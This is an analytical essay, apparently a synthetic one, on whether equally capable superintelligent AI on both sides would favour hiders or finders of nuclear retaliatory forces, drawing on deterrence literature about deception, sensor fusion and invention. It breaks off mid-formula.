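# Hiding against finding when both sides have superintelligent AI

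## What the question asks and how an answer could be measured

Many contests in war, espionage and computer security involve a hider, who conceals an object or a fact, and a finder, who tries to detect, locate or identify it. AI can help both. If AI systems come to far exceed human ability, and rival states have systems of about equal strength, it is not obvious whether hiders or finders would gain the advantage. The stakes are highest with nuclear weapons, where one power could use AI to hide the missiles it would fire back after an attack, while its rival uses equally capable AI to hunt for them.

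Strategists call such missiles a second-strike force, meaning weapons that can survive a first attack and retaliate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani explained that a first strike would be suicidal as long as the victim could still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Deterrence therefore depends on the missiles surviving, because an attacker that didn't fear retaliation would lose its main reason to hold back. A country that merely suspects its missiles can now be found may therefore build more warheads or let lower-ranking officers order a launch.

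States rely heavily on concealment to protect their nuclear arsenals. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), list three methods of protection: hardening (reinforced silos and bunkers), concealment, and redundancy (large and varied forces). Hardening has lost much of its value. By their figures, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. Arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War, which weakens redundancy and leaves states more dependent on concealment. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, while Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks. An attacker could instead try to cripple the rival's command network or shoot down its missiles in flight, but success there depends mostly on factors other than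 hiding and finding.

### The measure

Let P(h, f) be the chance that a finder of capability f finds what a hider of capability h conceals. Everything else stays fixed, including the stretch of ocean, the number of patrol aircraft and the time available for the search. P presumably rises with f and falls with h, but that doesn't determine what happens when both sides improve together. Under symmetric intelligence, hider and finder have the same capability a, and the question is whether the chance of discovery, P(a, a), rises, falls or stays level as a grows.

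Invented numbers for two imaginary worlds, each with three levels of capability, show why the answer is open. Entries where the two sides are equal are in bold.

| | World A, f = 1 | World A, f = 2 | World A, f = 3 | World B, f = 1 | World B, f = 2 | World B, f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | **0.30** | 0.60 | 0.80 | **0.60** | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| h = 2 | 0.20 | **0.45** | 0.70 | 0.30 | **0.45** | 0.60 |
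| h = 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.30** |

In both worlds a better finder does better along every row, and a better hider does better down every column. Yet as the two sides improve in step, the chance of discovery doubles in world A and halves in world B. Consider the move from level 1 to level 2. In world A the finder's improvement alone would lift the chance from 0.30 to 0.60, and the hider's improvement then pulls it back to 0.45. In world B the finder's improvement adds only 0.10 and the hider's takes away 0.25. So the sign depends on which side gets more out of the same increment. In the notation of calculus,

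dP(a, a)/da = ∂P/∂h + ∂P/∂f, with both terms taken at h = f = a,

where the first term is negative and the second positive. If they always match, P(a, a) stays level. That would happen, for example, if P depended only on the ratio of f to h. The construction has a close relative in Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, who write an attacker's expected success as a function of what both sides invest, though their variable is investment and not intelligence.

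A single number for capability is a simplification, because an AI could be superb at designing quiet propellers and mediocre at reading sonar. P also describes one hidden object, whereas an attacker who wants to escape retaliation must find every weapon. Nobody can measure P directly for nuclear forces. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who joined Lalwani in the 80,000 Hours interview, points out that a state cannot rehearse a disarming strike against every submarine its rival has. Evidence about equal opponents therefore has to come from mathematical models and from smaller contests in which researchers can vary the ability of both sides, such as image classifiers against altered images, or language models that try to deceive one another.

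### Why a lead is a different question

Much of the writing on AI and deterrence concerns a one-sided lead, in which f rises while h stays the same. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider what a country could do if it alone had artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that superintelligent AI could use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and swarms of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib are unsure that it could, partly because physics limits how far usable information from a submarine's engine noise can travel through churning seawater.

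*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) is the clearest example of the one-sided case. Its argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for an additional weapon with what the other must pay to neutralize it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for much less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the advantage shifts to the defender. Pimpale applies the same reasoning to search, using the example of large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones that only the leading country could build cheaply.

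The conclusion depends on the rival's costs staying fixed, as Pimpale makes explicit. If the rival has the same AI and its missiles also become a hundred times cheaper, at $10,000 each, the ratio returns to ten to one against the interceptor. Real costs are unlikely to fall by exactly the same factor on both sides, and a study of a one-sided lead leaves out whether they fall faster for the hider or for the finder. The invented table illustrates this. A level-3 finder facing a level-1 hider succeeds with probability 0.80 in both worlds, and a level-1 finder facing a level-3 hider succeeds with probability 0.10 in both. A reader who knew only those two entries could conclude that a large lead is worth having, but could not tell world A from world B.

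The writing on leads is still useful, since it describes the sensors and countermeasures that equal opponents would also use. But a forecast that a leading state will find its rival's submarines is not by itself evidence that P(a, a) rises.

### What "more intelligence" could mean

Greater intelligence might improve a hider or finder in at least three ways, and these need not all change P(a, a) in the same direction.

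The most modest improvement AI could offer is to choose better among options that people already know. A hider's AI could pick better moments to move a launcher. Crews already drive in short bursts, at night or under heavy cloud, according to Lalwani. A finder's AI could better decide where to point a satellite next. Better choices alone can make a large difference. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald modeled how space-based radar and other remote sensors could work together to follow mobile missiles, and concluded that simple operational countermeasures can easily keep the missiles survivable today.

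A side could also apply more computing power to the same methods. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, according to Winter-Levy, and machine learning could work through the backlog. At sea, it could combine data from sonar, detectors that register the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and satellite radar that picks up faint wakes. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Eli Sanchez examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar (listening without sending out a pulse) offers a real improvement in detection, and that the improvement is incremental. Gains of this type are probably limited, because processing cannot recover a trace that the sensors never recorded. A hider can also use computing power, for instance to simulate how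 its vehicles look to each known sensor and adjust them until they stand out less.

Invention is the hardest to bound. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast, so that a decade brings a century of progress. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The scenario speeds up only the finder's science, but the paper also lists possible inventions for both roles, including quantum magnetometers that might expose submarines and coatings that absorb radar and infrared to make ships and aircraft harder to detect. Some inventions may serve both roles. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*,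 observes that advances in undersea sensing, autonomous vehicles and communication can threaten missile submarines directly and can also protect them from whatever is hunting them.

Better choice could favor the hider while new sensors favor the finder, or the reverse, so a result about one should not be treated as a result about the others. The findings of MacDonald and Sanchez, for example, concern technologies that people can already describe. They are decent evidence about choice and computing power, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligent research program might invent. Winter-Levy sets such inventions aside because they are so hard to think through in advance.

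### What a finder looks for, and how it goes wrong

A finder looks for a signature, which is any measurable trace that a hidden object leaves. A missile truck's signature includes its shape, weight, engine heat, typical speed and radar echo. The finder has to pick the signature out of the background, which is what its sensors record when no hidden object is present. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies listen for submarines. The background is then the noise of the sea, including a growing amount from commercial shipping, and a modern submarine adds very little to it.

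The U.S. Army's *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* (2010), a field manual that newer doctrine has replaced, states the basic principle that the more closely a target resembles its background, the harder it is to tell the two apart. The hider has to create this resemblance for every sensor in use. Light foliage that hides a vehicle completely from the eye can be transparent to imaging radar, and a sensor that records several wavelengths may detect at one wavelength a target that is well concealed at another. The manual distinguishes hiding, which puts a barrier such as a net or smoke between target and sensor, from blending, which changes the target so that it looks like part of its surroundings.

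A hider can also add decoys, which are false objects built to produce the signature of real ones. The manual's example is a building made of two-by-fours and plywood, with a small charcoal pit inside to supply the heat. At sea, a navy can play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Decoys have to be convincing and in a believable place, so a decoy tank does not belong in the middle of a lake. A finder who recognizes a poor decoy will search the area around it harder, because decoys usually stand near the real thing.

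Showing the false and hiding the real are separate skills, and most deceptions combine them. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) describes a scheme by the deception researcher Barton Whaley, who drew on cases from war and stage magic and held that every deception has both parts. The difference matters when both sides are equally intelligent because the two skills have different limits. A real submarine must have a hull and push water aside, however clever its designers are. A fake submarine only has to produce the signals that the finder's sensors record, so its quality depends on money and on how much the hider knows about those sensors.

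Camouflage causes missed detections, in which the finder looks at a real object and takes it for background. Decoys cause false alarms, in which the finder reports an object that is not there. A finder can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. If it requires stronger evidence before raising an alarm, fewer decoys will fool it, but it will miss more real weapons.

False alarms matter most when real targets are rare. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and 100,000 ordinary trucks, and a finder's classifier recognizes 95 percent of the launchers but wrongly flags 1 percent of the trucks. It will flag 95 launchers and 1,000 trucks, so more than nine in ten alarms will be false, and it will miss 5 launchers. Winter-Levy says that in most unclassified models of a strike on mobile launchers, the attacker bombards the area around each suspected launcher with nuclear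 warheads. Each false alarm would therefore waste part of the attacker's limited supply of warheads.

Values of P(a, a) at different levels of intelligence can be meaningfully compared only if the finder is allowed the same number of false alarms at each level. Otherwise, a finder could flag every launcher by flagging every truck in the country, without learning which trucks were launchers.

### Three answers

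Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation expects AI to help the hider by making military deception more effective. If he is right, P(a, a) would fall among equals. Lonergan (2025), *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, quotes his description of AI as a "fog of war machine". In the Belfer Center brief, Lieber and Press argue that better sensors and faster data processing are making it harder than ever to hide. If that trend also holds between equals, P(a, a) rises. A third view is that equal intelligence cancels out and P(a, a) stays roughly level, because each new way to search prompts a new way to hide. Lalwani and Winter-Levy trace a similar cycle of moves and countermoves back to the early Cold War.

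## The view that intelligence favours the hider

Geist first made his case with Marjory Blumenthal, a RAND colleague, in *Military Deception* (2019), and expanded it in a book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). *Military Deception* disputed the belief, common among American commanders since the 1990s, that better information technology would favor finders. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, predicted that within the first quarter of the new century it would become possible to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface.

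That quarter-century is now over, and armies still surprise each other. In Operation Spiderweb, for example, Ukraine hid small drones in tractor-trailers and used them to blow up a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft (Singer, 2025, *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*). This counts against Fogleman's forecast, but it is weak evidence about equal superintelligences, because neither side had one and successful deceptions get more attention than failed ones. The case for the hider therefore rests mostly on reasoning about what each side can know.

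### The hider's head start

A hider knows where its own launchers are. It can park one in front of its own radars and infrared cameras, record it from every angle, and repeat the test after each change of netting or paint. The finder sees the launcher rarely, from a distance, and through sensors that the hider may be feeding false signals. Geist and Blumenthal quote a claim from an older study that, other things being equal, the deceiver has the advantage because he knows the truth and can assume his adversary is eagerly looking for signs of it.

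That eagerness lets the hider plant evidence. Maurin (2026) recalls in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that his first mission one night in January 2025, at a command post in Pokrovsk, Ukraine, was to make a fake radio call, knowing that Russian forces were listening. A more sensitive Russian receiver would only have picked up the false message more clearly.

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who reviewed Geist's book, accepts this part of the argument. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin (2025) points out that a state can test countermeasures in simulated attacks on its own forces, while its rival has to plan a strike without knowing what those countermeasures will be. He finds it absurd to suppose that a nuclear power would watch its forces become vulnerable and do nothing. Missile designers responded to missile defenses by adding multiple warheads and devices to help them get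 through, and air forces responded to radar by jamming it, dropping clouds of reflective chaff and flying low.

But the hider has this head start at every level of capability, so it can explain why P(a, a) is low but not why it would fall as a rises. For P(a, a) to fall, extra intelligence must help the hider more than the finder. According to Lin, Geist argues that AI would indeed be most useful to the state developing countermeasures.

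One reason to agree with him is that people have practiced deception rather badly. Geist and Blumenthal describe it as haphazard for most of its history. They quote a description of British planners in the Second World War working "much in the manner of college students perpetrating a hoax", yet those planners persuaded the Germans to expect the invasion of France in the wrong place. Commanders have often hesitated to divert resources from direct attacks to deception. If so much of deception's potential is unused, the first capable AI planners could improve it a great deal. That gain would come from using existing potential, though, and might not continue once both sides plan deception well.

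### The fog-of-war machine

Machine learning can already improve fakes automatically. In a generative adversarial network, one program (the generator) produces fake examples and another (the discriminator) tries to tell them from real ones. Each improves by learning from the other's output. Researchers first made photorealistic faces of people who do not exist this way. Geist and Blumenthal suggest adapting the method to produce the sensor signatures of important military targets. A hider is well placed to do this because the discriminator needs genuine examples to learn from, and the hider can record its own equipment as often as it likes.

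A deception needs a convincing fake and a plan for where to put it, when to show it and what the real forces should do meanwhile. Geist and Blumenthal call an automated planner for all of this a "fog of war machine", after the phrase for what commanders do not know about a battle. According to Karadeniz (2025), in a review titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, the components Geist discusses in his book include manipulated images, fake communications for the enemy to intercept, false information inserted in real time, and physical objects built to fool AI classifiers.

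Geist returned to the idea as a co-author of the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that the U.S. military look for ways to use AI for deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the AI would direct swarms of decoys, generate radio traffic, time troop movements to coincide with gaps in satellite coverage, and deliberately reveal some real forces when that added to the confusion. The RAND team treats confusion as a constrained optimization problem, which means searching for the plan that confuses the finder most within a fixed budget.

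In outline, such a planner would work as follows:

1. It models how the hider's forces look to each of the rival's known sensors.
2. It proposes combinations of decoys, movements, coverings and false signals that the hider can afford.
3. It runs each plan against a simulated finder and records how often that finder locates the real weapons.
4. It carries out the plan with the lowest score, and starts again when the satellites or the forces have moved.

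Suppose the simulated finder locates a launcher 40 percent of the time when the hider relies on nets, 25 percent when the hider spends the same money on decoys, and 10 percent when the hider moves the launcher only during gaps in satellite coverage. The planner would choose the third option. A human staff could make the same comparison, but a machine could make it for millions of plans and repeat it every hour.

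### Misleading the finder or only confusing it

The wartime trick about the invasion of France was a misleading deception, meaning that it pushed the Germans toward one definite false belief, that the Allies would land at the Pas-de-Calais rather than Normandy. An ambiguity-increasing deception makes the truth harder to pick out without favouring any particular false belief. Geist and Blumenthal illustrate it with a computer-generated picture that looks like a room at first glance but contains no object anyone can name. They ask whether an army could create the same effect on a battlefield with decoys, fake signals and carefully arranged real equipment, so that neither analysts nor their AI could make sense of the data.

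Misleading and ambiguity-increasing deception protect a missile in different ways. If a missile is in the third of four shelters, undisturbed sensor data might leave the finder 85 percent sure of shelter 3, with a 5 percent chance for each of the others. Misleading deception might make the finder 85 percent sure of shelter 1 instead, so an attacker with a single warhead would fire there and miss. After ambiguity-increasing deception, the finder might give each shelter a 25 percent chance, so the attacker would have to guess and would hit the missile one time in four.

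Misleading therefore protects better when it works, but it can fail badly. A finder who discovers that the signals at shelter 1 are fake can rule that shelter out and may start to wonder what the fakery was meant to hide. Confusion leaves no false story to expose, but an attacker with four warheads could destroy all four shelters. Ambiguity protects a nuclear force only if there are more plausible hiding places than the attacker has warheads to spare.

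Geist's book takes the idea further with "engineered multistability", a term he borrowed from cognitive science. As Karadeniz explains it, a state would arrange its forces so that any sensor reading supports several contradictory interpretations, none of which the observer can confirm or rule out.

### Making real signals look fake

A finder could try to train a detector to tell fake signals from genuine ones, as some programs do with deepfake images. Such a detector learns small statistical differences between the two, so it needs examples known to be real. Geist and Blumenthal expect hiders to keep those examples scarce and to spoil them by adding the telltale flaws of deepfakes to genuine signals.

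Suppose, for example, that 90 percent of a hider's fake radio messages have a faint ripple, but only 1 percent of its genuine ones do. A detector can learn to reject any message with a ripple. If the hider then adds the ripple to 90 percent of its genuine messages, the ripple becomes equally common in both kinds and no longer helps the finder tell them apart. A finder that kept the old rule would reject 90 percent of the genuine messages, and one that retrained its detector on newly intercepted traffic would learn that ripples are normal.

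Giving real signals the same flaws as the fakes is easier than making perfect fakes. The method suits radio traffic especially well, because the sender controls every detail of a transmission. It is harder to apply to physical objects, since a missile truck weighing many tons cannot be made to leave the shallow tire tracks that a plywood decoy may leave. A finder may also have clean recordings from before the deception began, or from equipment that it captured or watched in peacetime. Spoiled training data is therefore a good argument for the hider where the finder depends on signals that the hider can alter at will, and a weaker one where it depends on heat, weight and sound.

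### Why more sensors might not settle it

A finder with many kinds of sensors could compare them to catch the inconsistencies, but it would have to solve a hard problem. Engineers call it multisource-multitarget information fusion, which means combining reports from several sensors to work out the paths of several objects. If a radar sees ten identical trucks in one sweep and ten in the next, there are 3,628,800 ways to match the first set of dots to the second. A third sweep raises the number to about 13 trillion. If the hider adds ten decoy trucks, the number for three sweeps is about 6 followed by 36 zeros.

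Algorithms can avoid checking every possibility, and for two sweeps they can find the best match quickly. With three or more sweeps the general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method guaranteed to find the best answer to every large case in a practical time. Geist bases one of his book's two main arguments on such results. As Lin summarizes it, more data can rule out false pictures of the battlefield, but it also requires more computation, and that requirement grows faster than computing power can.

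Working systems therefore rely on approximations. They might ignore any match that would require a truck to exceed its top speed, or assume that vehicles keep moving in roughly the same direction. Geist and Blumenthal think a hider could exploit each shortcut. Two trucks could enter a tunnel together, for instance, and come out in the opposite order. They add that current methods work fairly well with little noise or clutter but quickly get worse with more. Some analysts consider the usual methods unsound, meaning that they could give wrong answers even with good data and flawless programming.

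Lin has two doubts about the argument from computation. First, the intractability results apply to the worst case, and the battlefields commanders actually face may be much easier. Second, a finder may not need the best answer. Some algorithms guarantee a result within a known factor of the best one (for example, at least half as good) with far less computation. If the designers of these algorithms understand the problem well enough to make good simplifying assumptions, the finder could still have a large advantage.

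Both doubts are reasonable, but they are weaker against an intelligent hider. Worst cases may be rare when no one is trying to create them, but a fog-of-war machine would deliberately look for hard arrangements of trucks, as far as roads, fuel and budgets allow. An approximation also guarantees only that an explanation fits the data nearly as well as the best one, not that it is close to the truth. If a hider has made two very different explanations fit almost equally well, both the optimal answer and a nearly optimal one may put the missile in the wrong valley.

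Geist's computational argument is less secure than the book's other main argument, which concerns unreliable data. A superintelligent finder could replace unsound methods, invent better approximations and use far more computing power, but none of this would make the data reliable. The finder needs some theory of which reports to trust. Lin explains that it cannot get this theory from the reports alone, because any data that might support the theory could also be unreliable.

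Suppose a finder assumes that missile launchers always travel with escort vehicles. The hider sends its launchers out alone and its escorts out with empty trucks. Every camera and radar reading is accurate, but each one makes the finder more confident in the wrong answer. Geist and Blumenthal argue that this limit applies to any means of fusing information, and that wrong assumptions would mislead even a superintelligent AI. According to ScienceBlog, the 2026 RAND report repeats the point and adds that such an AI could not analyze information it does not have. In that account, a clever hider could use cheap decoys and electronic tricks to keep a much better-resourced finder guessing.

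A review quoted by the bookseller Schweitzer Online goes further and credits Geist with the view that subterfuge can make even the smartest agent self-destructively stupid. This seems too strong as a general rule. A very intelligent finder might notice that its belief about escorts is only an assumption, consider what follows if it is false, and conclude that it does not know where the launchers are. It would then be uncertain but not fooled. For a state trying to protect its missiles, however, an uncertain enemy is nearly as good as a mistaken one, provided that the enemy cannot strike every place the missiles might be.

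### What the hider does not know

If wrong assumptions mislead a superintelligent finder, they should also mislead a superintelligent hider. The fog-of-war machine tests its plans on a simulated finder, and the hider knows much less about the rival's sensors and software than about its own launchers. In the earlier example, moving during satellite gaps looked best because the simulated finder located the launcher only 10 percent of the time. If the rival has a satellite covering those gaps that the hider doesn't know about, the true figure might be 60 percent, which is worse than using nets. The planner would pick this plan because the simulation was wrong about it. The more thoroughly it searches for plans that score well, the more likely it is to find one that does so only because of a mistake in its model.

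Practice would normally correct such errors, but a deceiver seldom learns whether a trick has worked. The generator in a generative adversarial network gets feedback on every fake, whereas a state hiding its nuclear missiles may get none unless there is a war. A rival that has seen through the deception also has good reason to pretend it hasn't. Geist and Blumenthal acknowledge the difficulty, quoting the strategist Paul Bracken on how hard it is to prove that a deception will work, and concede that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than useless.

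A careful hider could respond by choosing a plan that does fairly well against many possible finders, including some with unconfirmed sensors. In the example, it might prefer decoys, at 25 percent, and give up the apparent gain from the satellite gaps. This caution makes the hider's advantage smaller but more reliable. It helps least against inventions, because a planner can hardly simulate a sensor that depends on physics the hider has not thought of. The case for the hider is therefore stronger when AI brings better choices and more computing power than when it brings new science.

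The finder can also simulate the hider. It could build its own fog-of-war machine, work out where it would hide with the rival's roads, budget and equipment, and search those places first. Geist recognizes that the technology serves both purposes. In Karadeniz's account of the book, the techniques that might find submarines at sea are also the most powerful tools for preventing their detection. An equally intelligent opponent could reproduce a predictable planner's reasoning and identify the same hiding place.

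The hider can avoid this by choosing at random among several good plans. The finder may then work out the probability of each plan, but it cannot deduce which one the hider drew, however intelligent it is. After both sides have simulated each other, the hider's remaining head start is mainly this private knowledge, which is more valuable when there are more good plans. The finder has a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly among ten equally good hiding places, but an even chance if there are only two. A smarter hider could add good plans by designing new kinds of concealment, or a smarter finder could reduce their number. Geist and Blumenthal give good reasons to think that more than one good plan will remain, but they do not show that the number must grow.

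### What it would mean for stability

Lonergan reads Geist as expecting a world that favours hiders to be calm, because deception would let nuclear deterrence hold. In the book, Geist writes that states will have to seek security "by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness", because they can no longer deny those adversaries a reliable means of destroying their arsenals. Karadeniz, who quotes the line, admires the book but objects that it has no specific recommendations for arms control or crisis management and contains little on regions such as South Asia.

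Geist and Blumenthal are more pessimistic in their 2019 article. They observe that deception can help an attacker as well as a defender, and that it does not reduce the damage from attacks that succeed. They expect a "deception-dominant" world in which countries can no longer judge whether attack or defense has the advantage, and in which they spend more on vigilance and feel less secure. Even sincere efforts to build trust would suffer, because each side could suspect that the other had staged whatever it showed inspectors. Tucker (2026) reports in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* that a U.S. special operations leader has since voiced a similar worry.

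These positions are compatible, because a rival that cannot find a country's missiles cannot reliably count them either. Being unable to find them discourages a surprise attack, while being unable to count them encourages an arms race. Which effect matters more may depend on how confident each state is in its own forces. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the more confident nuclear states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed, though he notes that the evidence is still thin. If he is right, the hider also has to believe that its missiles are safe, and a state that relies on deception may be unable to check.

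## The view that intelligence favours the finder

During parts of the Cold War, the U.S. Navy was trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea, even though Western experts often described both superpowers' missile submarines as practically invulnerable. According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023), the Soviet Union relied on hiding its submarines but often did not know whether this was working. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because a few breakthroughs by the finder can make the safest part of an arsenal the most vulnerable without its owner noticing.

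However, the two sides were not equals. Winter-Levy explains in the 80,000 Hours interview that Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to reach the open ocean through narrow chokepoints, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, he says, the American advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike. Expecting finders to gain against equals requires a reason to think that better sensors, better analysis or new inventions would help them more than they would help hiders.

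### Better sensors, watching for longer

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. In a Belfer Center brief based on the article, they compare the present with the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud missiles.

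Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, recounts how badly that search went. The coalition flew about 1,500 strikes against the launchers in 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about eighty, and special forces claimed about twenty more. The official postwar survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of what the aircraft hit seems to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers on radar and infrared.

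Lieber and Press argue that the United States could now attempt the same task with better radar satellites, drones and unattended ground sensors, and could send the results to commanders much faster. Press's 2023 paper also describes satellites that search for underground facilities and instruments that identify vapors leaking from buildings. Near important sites, seismic, acoustic and radiation sensors can identify passing vehicles and sometimes their cargo.

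He also emphasizes how long these sensors can watch. A satellite that passes overhead once a day takes snapshots, but a drone that circles for a day records which gate a launcher uses, how many vehicles go with it and where it stops. Knowing those habits helps the finder later, when the launcher leaves its base in a crisis. The finder can also keep the recordings and analyze them again with better software, even if the hider has since changed its habits.

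This evidence shows that finders have much better equipment than they had in 1991, but not how the balance has changed, since hiders have had the same years to improve. Press acknowledges that nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can measure the current balance precisely, though he thinks its direction is clear. His evidence also mixes better analysis with more sensors, whereas P(a, a) holds the number of patrols and the search time fixed. His claims about what a computer can do with the data bear most directly on intelligence.

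### Combining weak signals

Press considers the growth in processing power perhaps the most important of the trends he lists, because machine learning is good at finding faint patterns in noise. A mobile missile leaves many faint traces. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that most countries keep launch crews and warhead crews apart for safety. The two crews and their guards have to communicate, and a rival can listen in or follow their vehicles through hacked security cameras, mobile phones and automatic license plate readers.

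None of these traces would identify a launcher by itself, but several together might. Bayes's rule gives the arithmetic:

odds after the clues = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ × …

Each L is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a clue is among launchers than among ordinary trucks. Take again the country with 100 launchers and 100,000 trucks, so that the odds against a given vehicle being a launcher are 1,000 to 1. Suppose there are four clues, each ten times more common among launchers:

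| Evidence about one vehicle | Odds that it is a launcher |
|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000 |
| Radar echo of the right length | 1 to 100 |
| Also coded radio traffic nearby | 1 to 10 |
| Also a recent stop near a missile base | 1 to 1 |
| Also an escort of the usual size | 10 to 1 |

An analyst who followed up every suitable radar echo would nearly always find an ordinary truck, but a finder with all four clues would be right ten times out of eleven. Software could check four kinds of evidence for 100,000 vehicles every few minutes, which no human staff could do.

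Combining signals also makes partial concealment less useful, because the hider has to defeat all the sensors at once, as The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, observes. In the example, a hider who removes one of the four clues still leaves the finder with even odds, and would have to remove three to bring the odds back to 1 to 100.

However, the multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that among launchers, and also among trucks, the presence of one clue doesn't change the chance of another. An intelligent hider would try to break that condition. Parking a launcher in a tunnel hides several clues at once. A decoy convoy that plays recorded radio traffic, stops near a base and brings the usual escort produces all four clues, and a finder who treated them as independent would be wrongly confident that it had found a launcher. Fusion is therefore powerful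 against a hider who deals with each sensor separately, but less so against one who plans for all of them together, as Geist's fog-of-war machine would. The finder must also know that all four clues came from the same vehicle, which is the matching problem that Geist expects to overwhelm computers.

Press replies that although early AI was easy to fool, more training data and faster processors will keep making it harder to hide. He adds that even sceptics of AI concede that commanders will become less confident that their forces can survive. But more data only helps if the finder can trust it, which Geist disputes, and commanders could lose confidence even if P(a, a) did not change.

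Loss is more cautious about AI. He concluded in 2019 that image recognition would bring only marginal gains, far short of the certainty that a disarming strike requires. But he warned that a marginal gain might look good enough to a leader who expected an enemy attack anyway. His judgment was about the image recognition of that time, so it is weak evidence about what a superintelligent finder could do.

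### Sensors that nobody has invented yet

Hiders design their protection against the sensors they know about. Submarine builders have spent decades making hulls and propellers quieter because navies search for submarines mainly by listening. If an AI research program found a way to detect some other trace of a submarine, that quietness would no longer help, and the navy that owned the submarines could not replace them quickly. Press thinks quantum sensors might detect things that conventional instruments cannot, and wrote in 2023 that even doubters expected fairly mature systems in about a decade.

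The argument requires the finder to invent faster than the hider, because an equally intelligent hider would be inventing too. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a principle that could create this difference. Even an infinitely capable AI could speed up a research program only so much, because people would still have to run the experiments. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which holds that the part of a job that cannot be accelerated limits how fast the whole job can go.

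Suppose a finder needs ten years to develop a new sensor, eight for research and two for sea trials. The hider also needs ten years to field a submarine that defeats it, four for design and six in the shipyard. If equally capable AI makes research and design ten times faster for both sides, the finder finishes in 2.8 years and the hider in 6.4, which gives the finder a lead of 3.6 years where there had been a tie.

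With different numbers, the gap would favor the hider. Pimpale describes how a leading state might search the oceans, and the finder would have to do most of the building. It would have to launch radar satellites and others that send down pulses of light, which in clear weather might reveal even a stationary submarine within 200 meters of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow whatever the satellites found. A submarine that could dive deeper or stay under cloud could already partly evade the light pulses. On land, Pimpale accepts that defenders could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly.

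The argument from invention is thus strongest when a discovery works with equipment the finder already has. A new way to read old sonar recordings can be used without building anything. It also gives less warning, as Winter-Levy points out, since a rival would see sensors being installed across the sea floor but might not notice a sudden improvement in how a state processes its intelligence. The hider's best defense would be to study recordings of its own submarines with equally capable AI and find any trace that gives them away before the finder does. It could then change their routes, depths or speeds, but if the trace came from the hull itself, the submarines would stay exposed until the navy could alter them.

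People who expect superintelligence to expose nuclear forces differ in how confident they are. Aschenbrenner, whose claim Goldstein and Salib examine, says superintelligence could do this. According to Lonergan, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wrote together on strategy for superintelligence, think a great power's development of it could create opportunities for a disarming strike. The review *Deterrence under Uncertainty* quotes a warning from Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, that does not depend on superintelligence. She says ubiquitous sensing and big data analysis make it possible to "reliably detect" retaliatory forces.

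In his longer study, Pimpale estimates that a state could be ready two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, in a scenario set in the mid-2030s. He calls the analysis qualitative because much of the information needed for a numerical one is secret. The scenario requires only known technologies that AI makes cheap enough to deploy in bulk, not superintelligence or new physics. Like his argument about costs, the scenario assumes that one state leads in AI, so the timetable does not apply to equal powers.

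### Covering every hiding place

A model by Garfinkel and Dafoe suggests how a finder could gain even if both sides improved equally. They studied software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to break into a system. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds and repairs D, each searching at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

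min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

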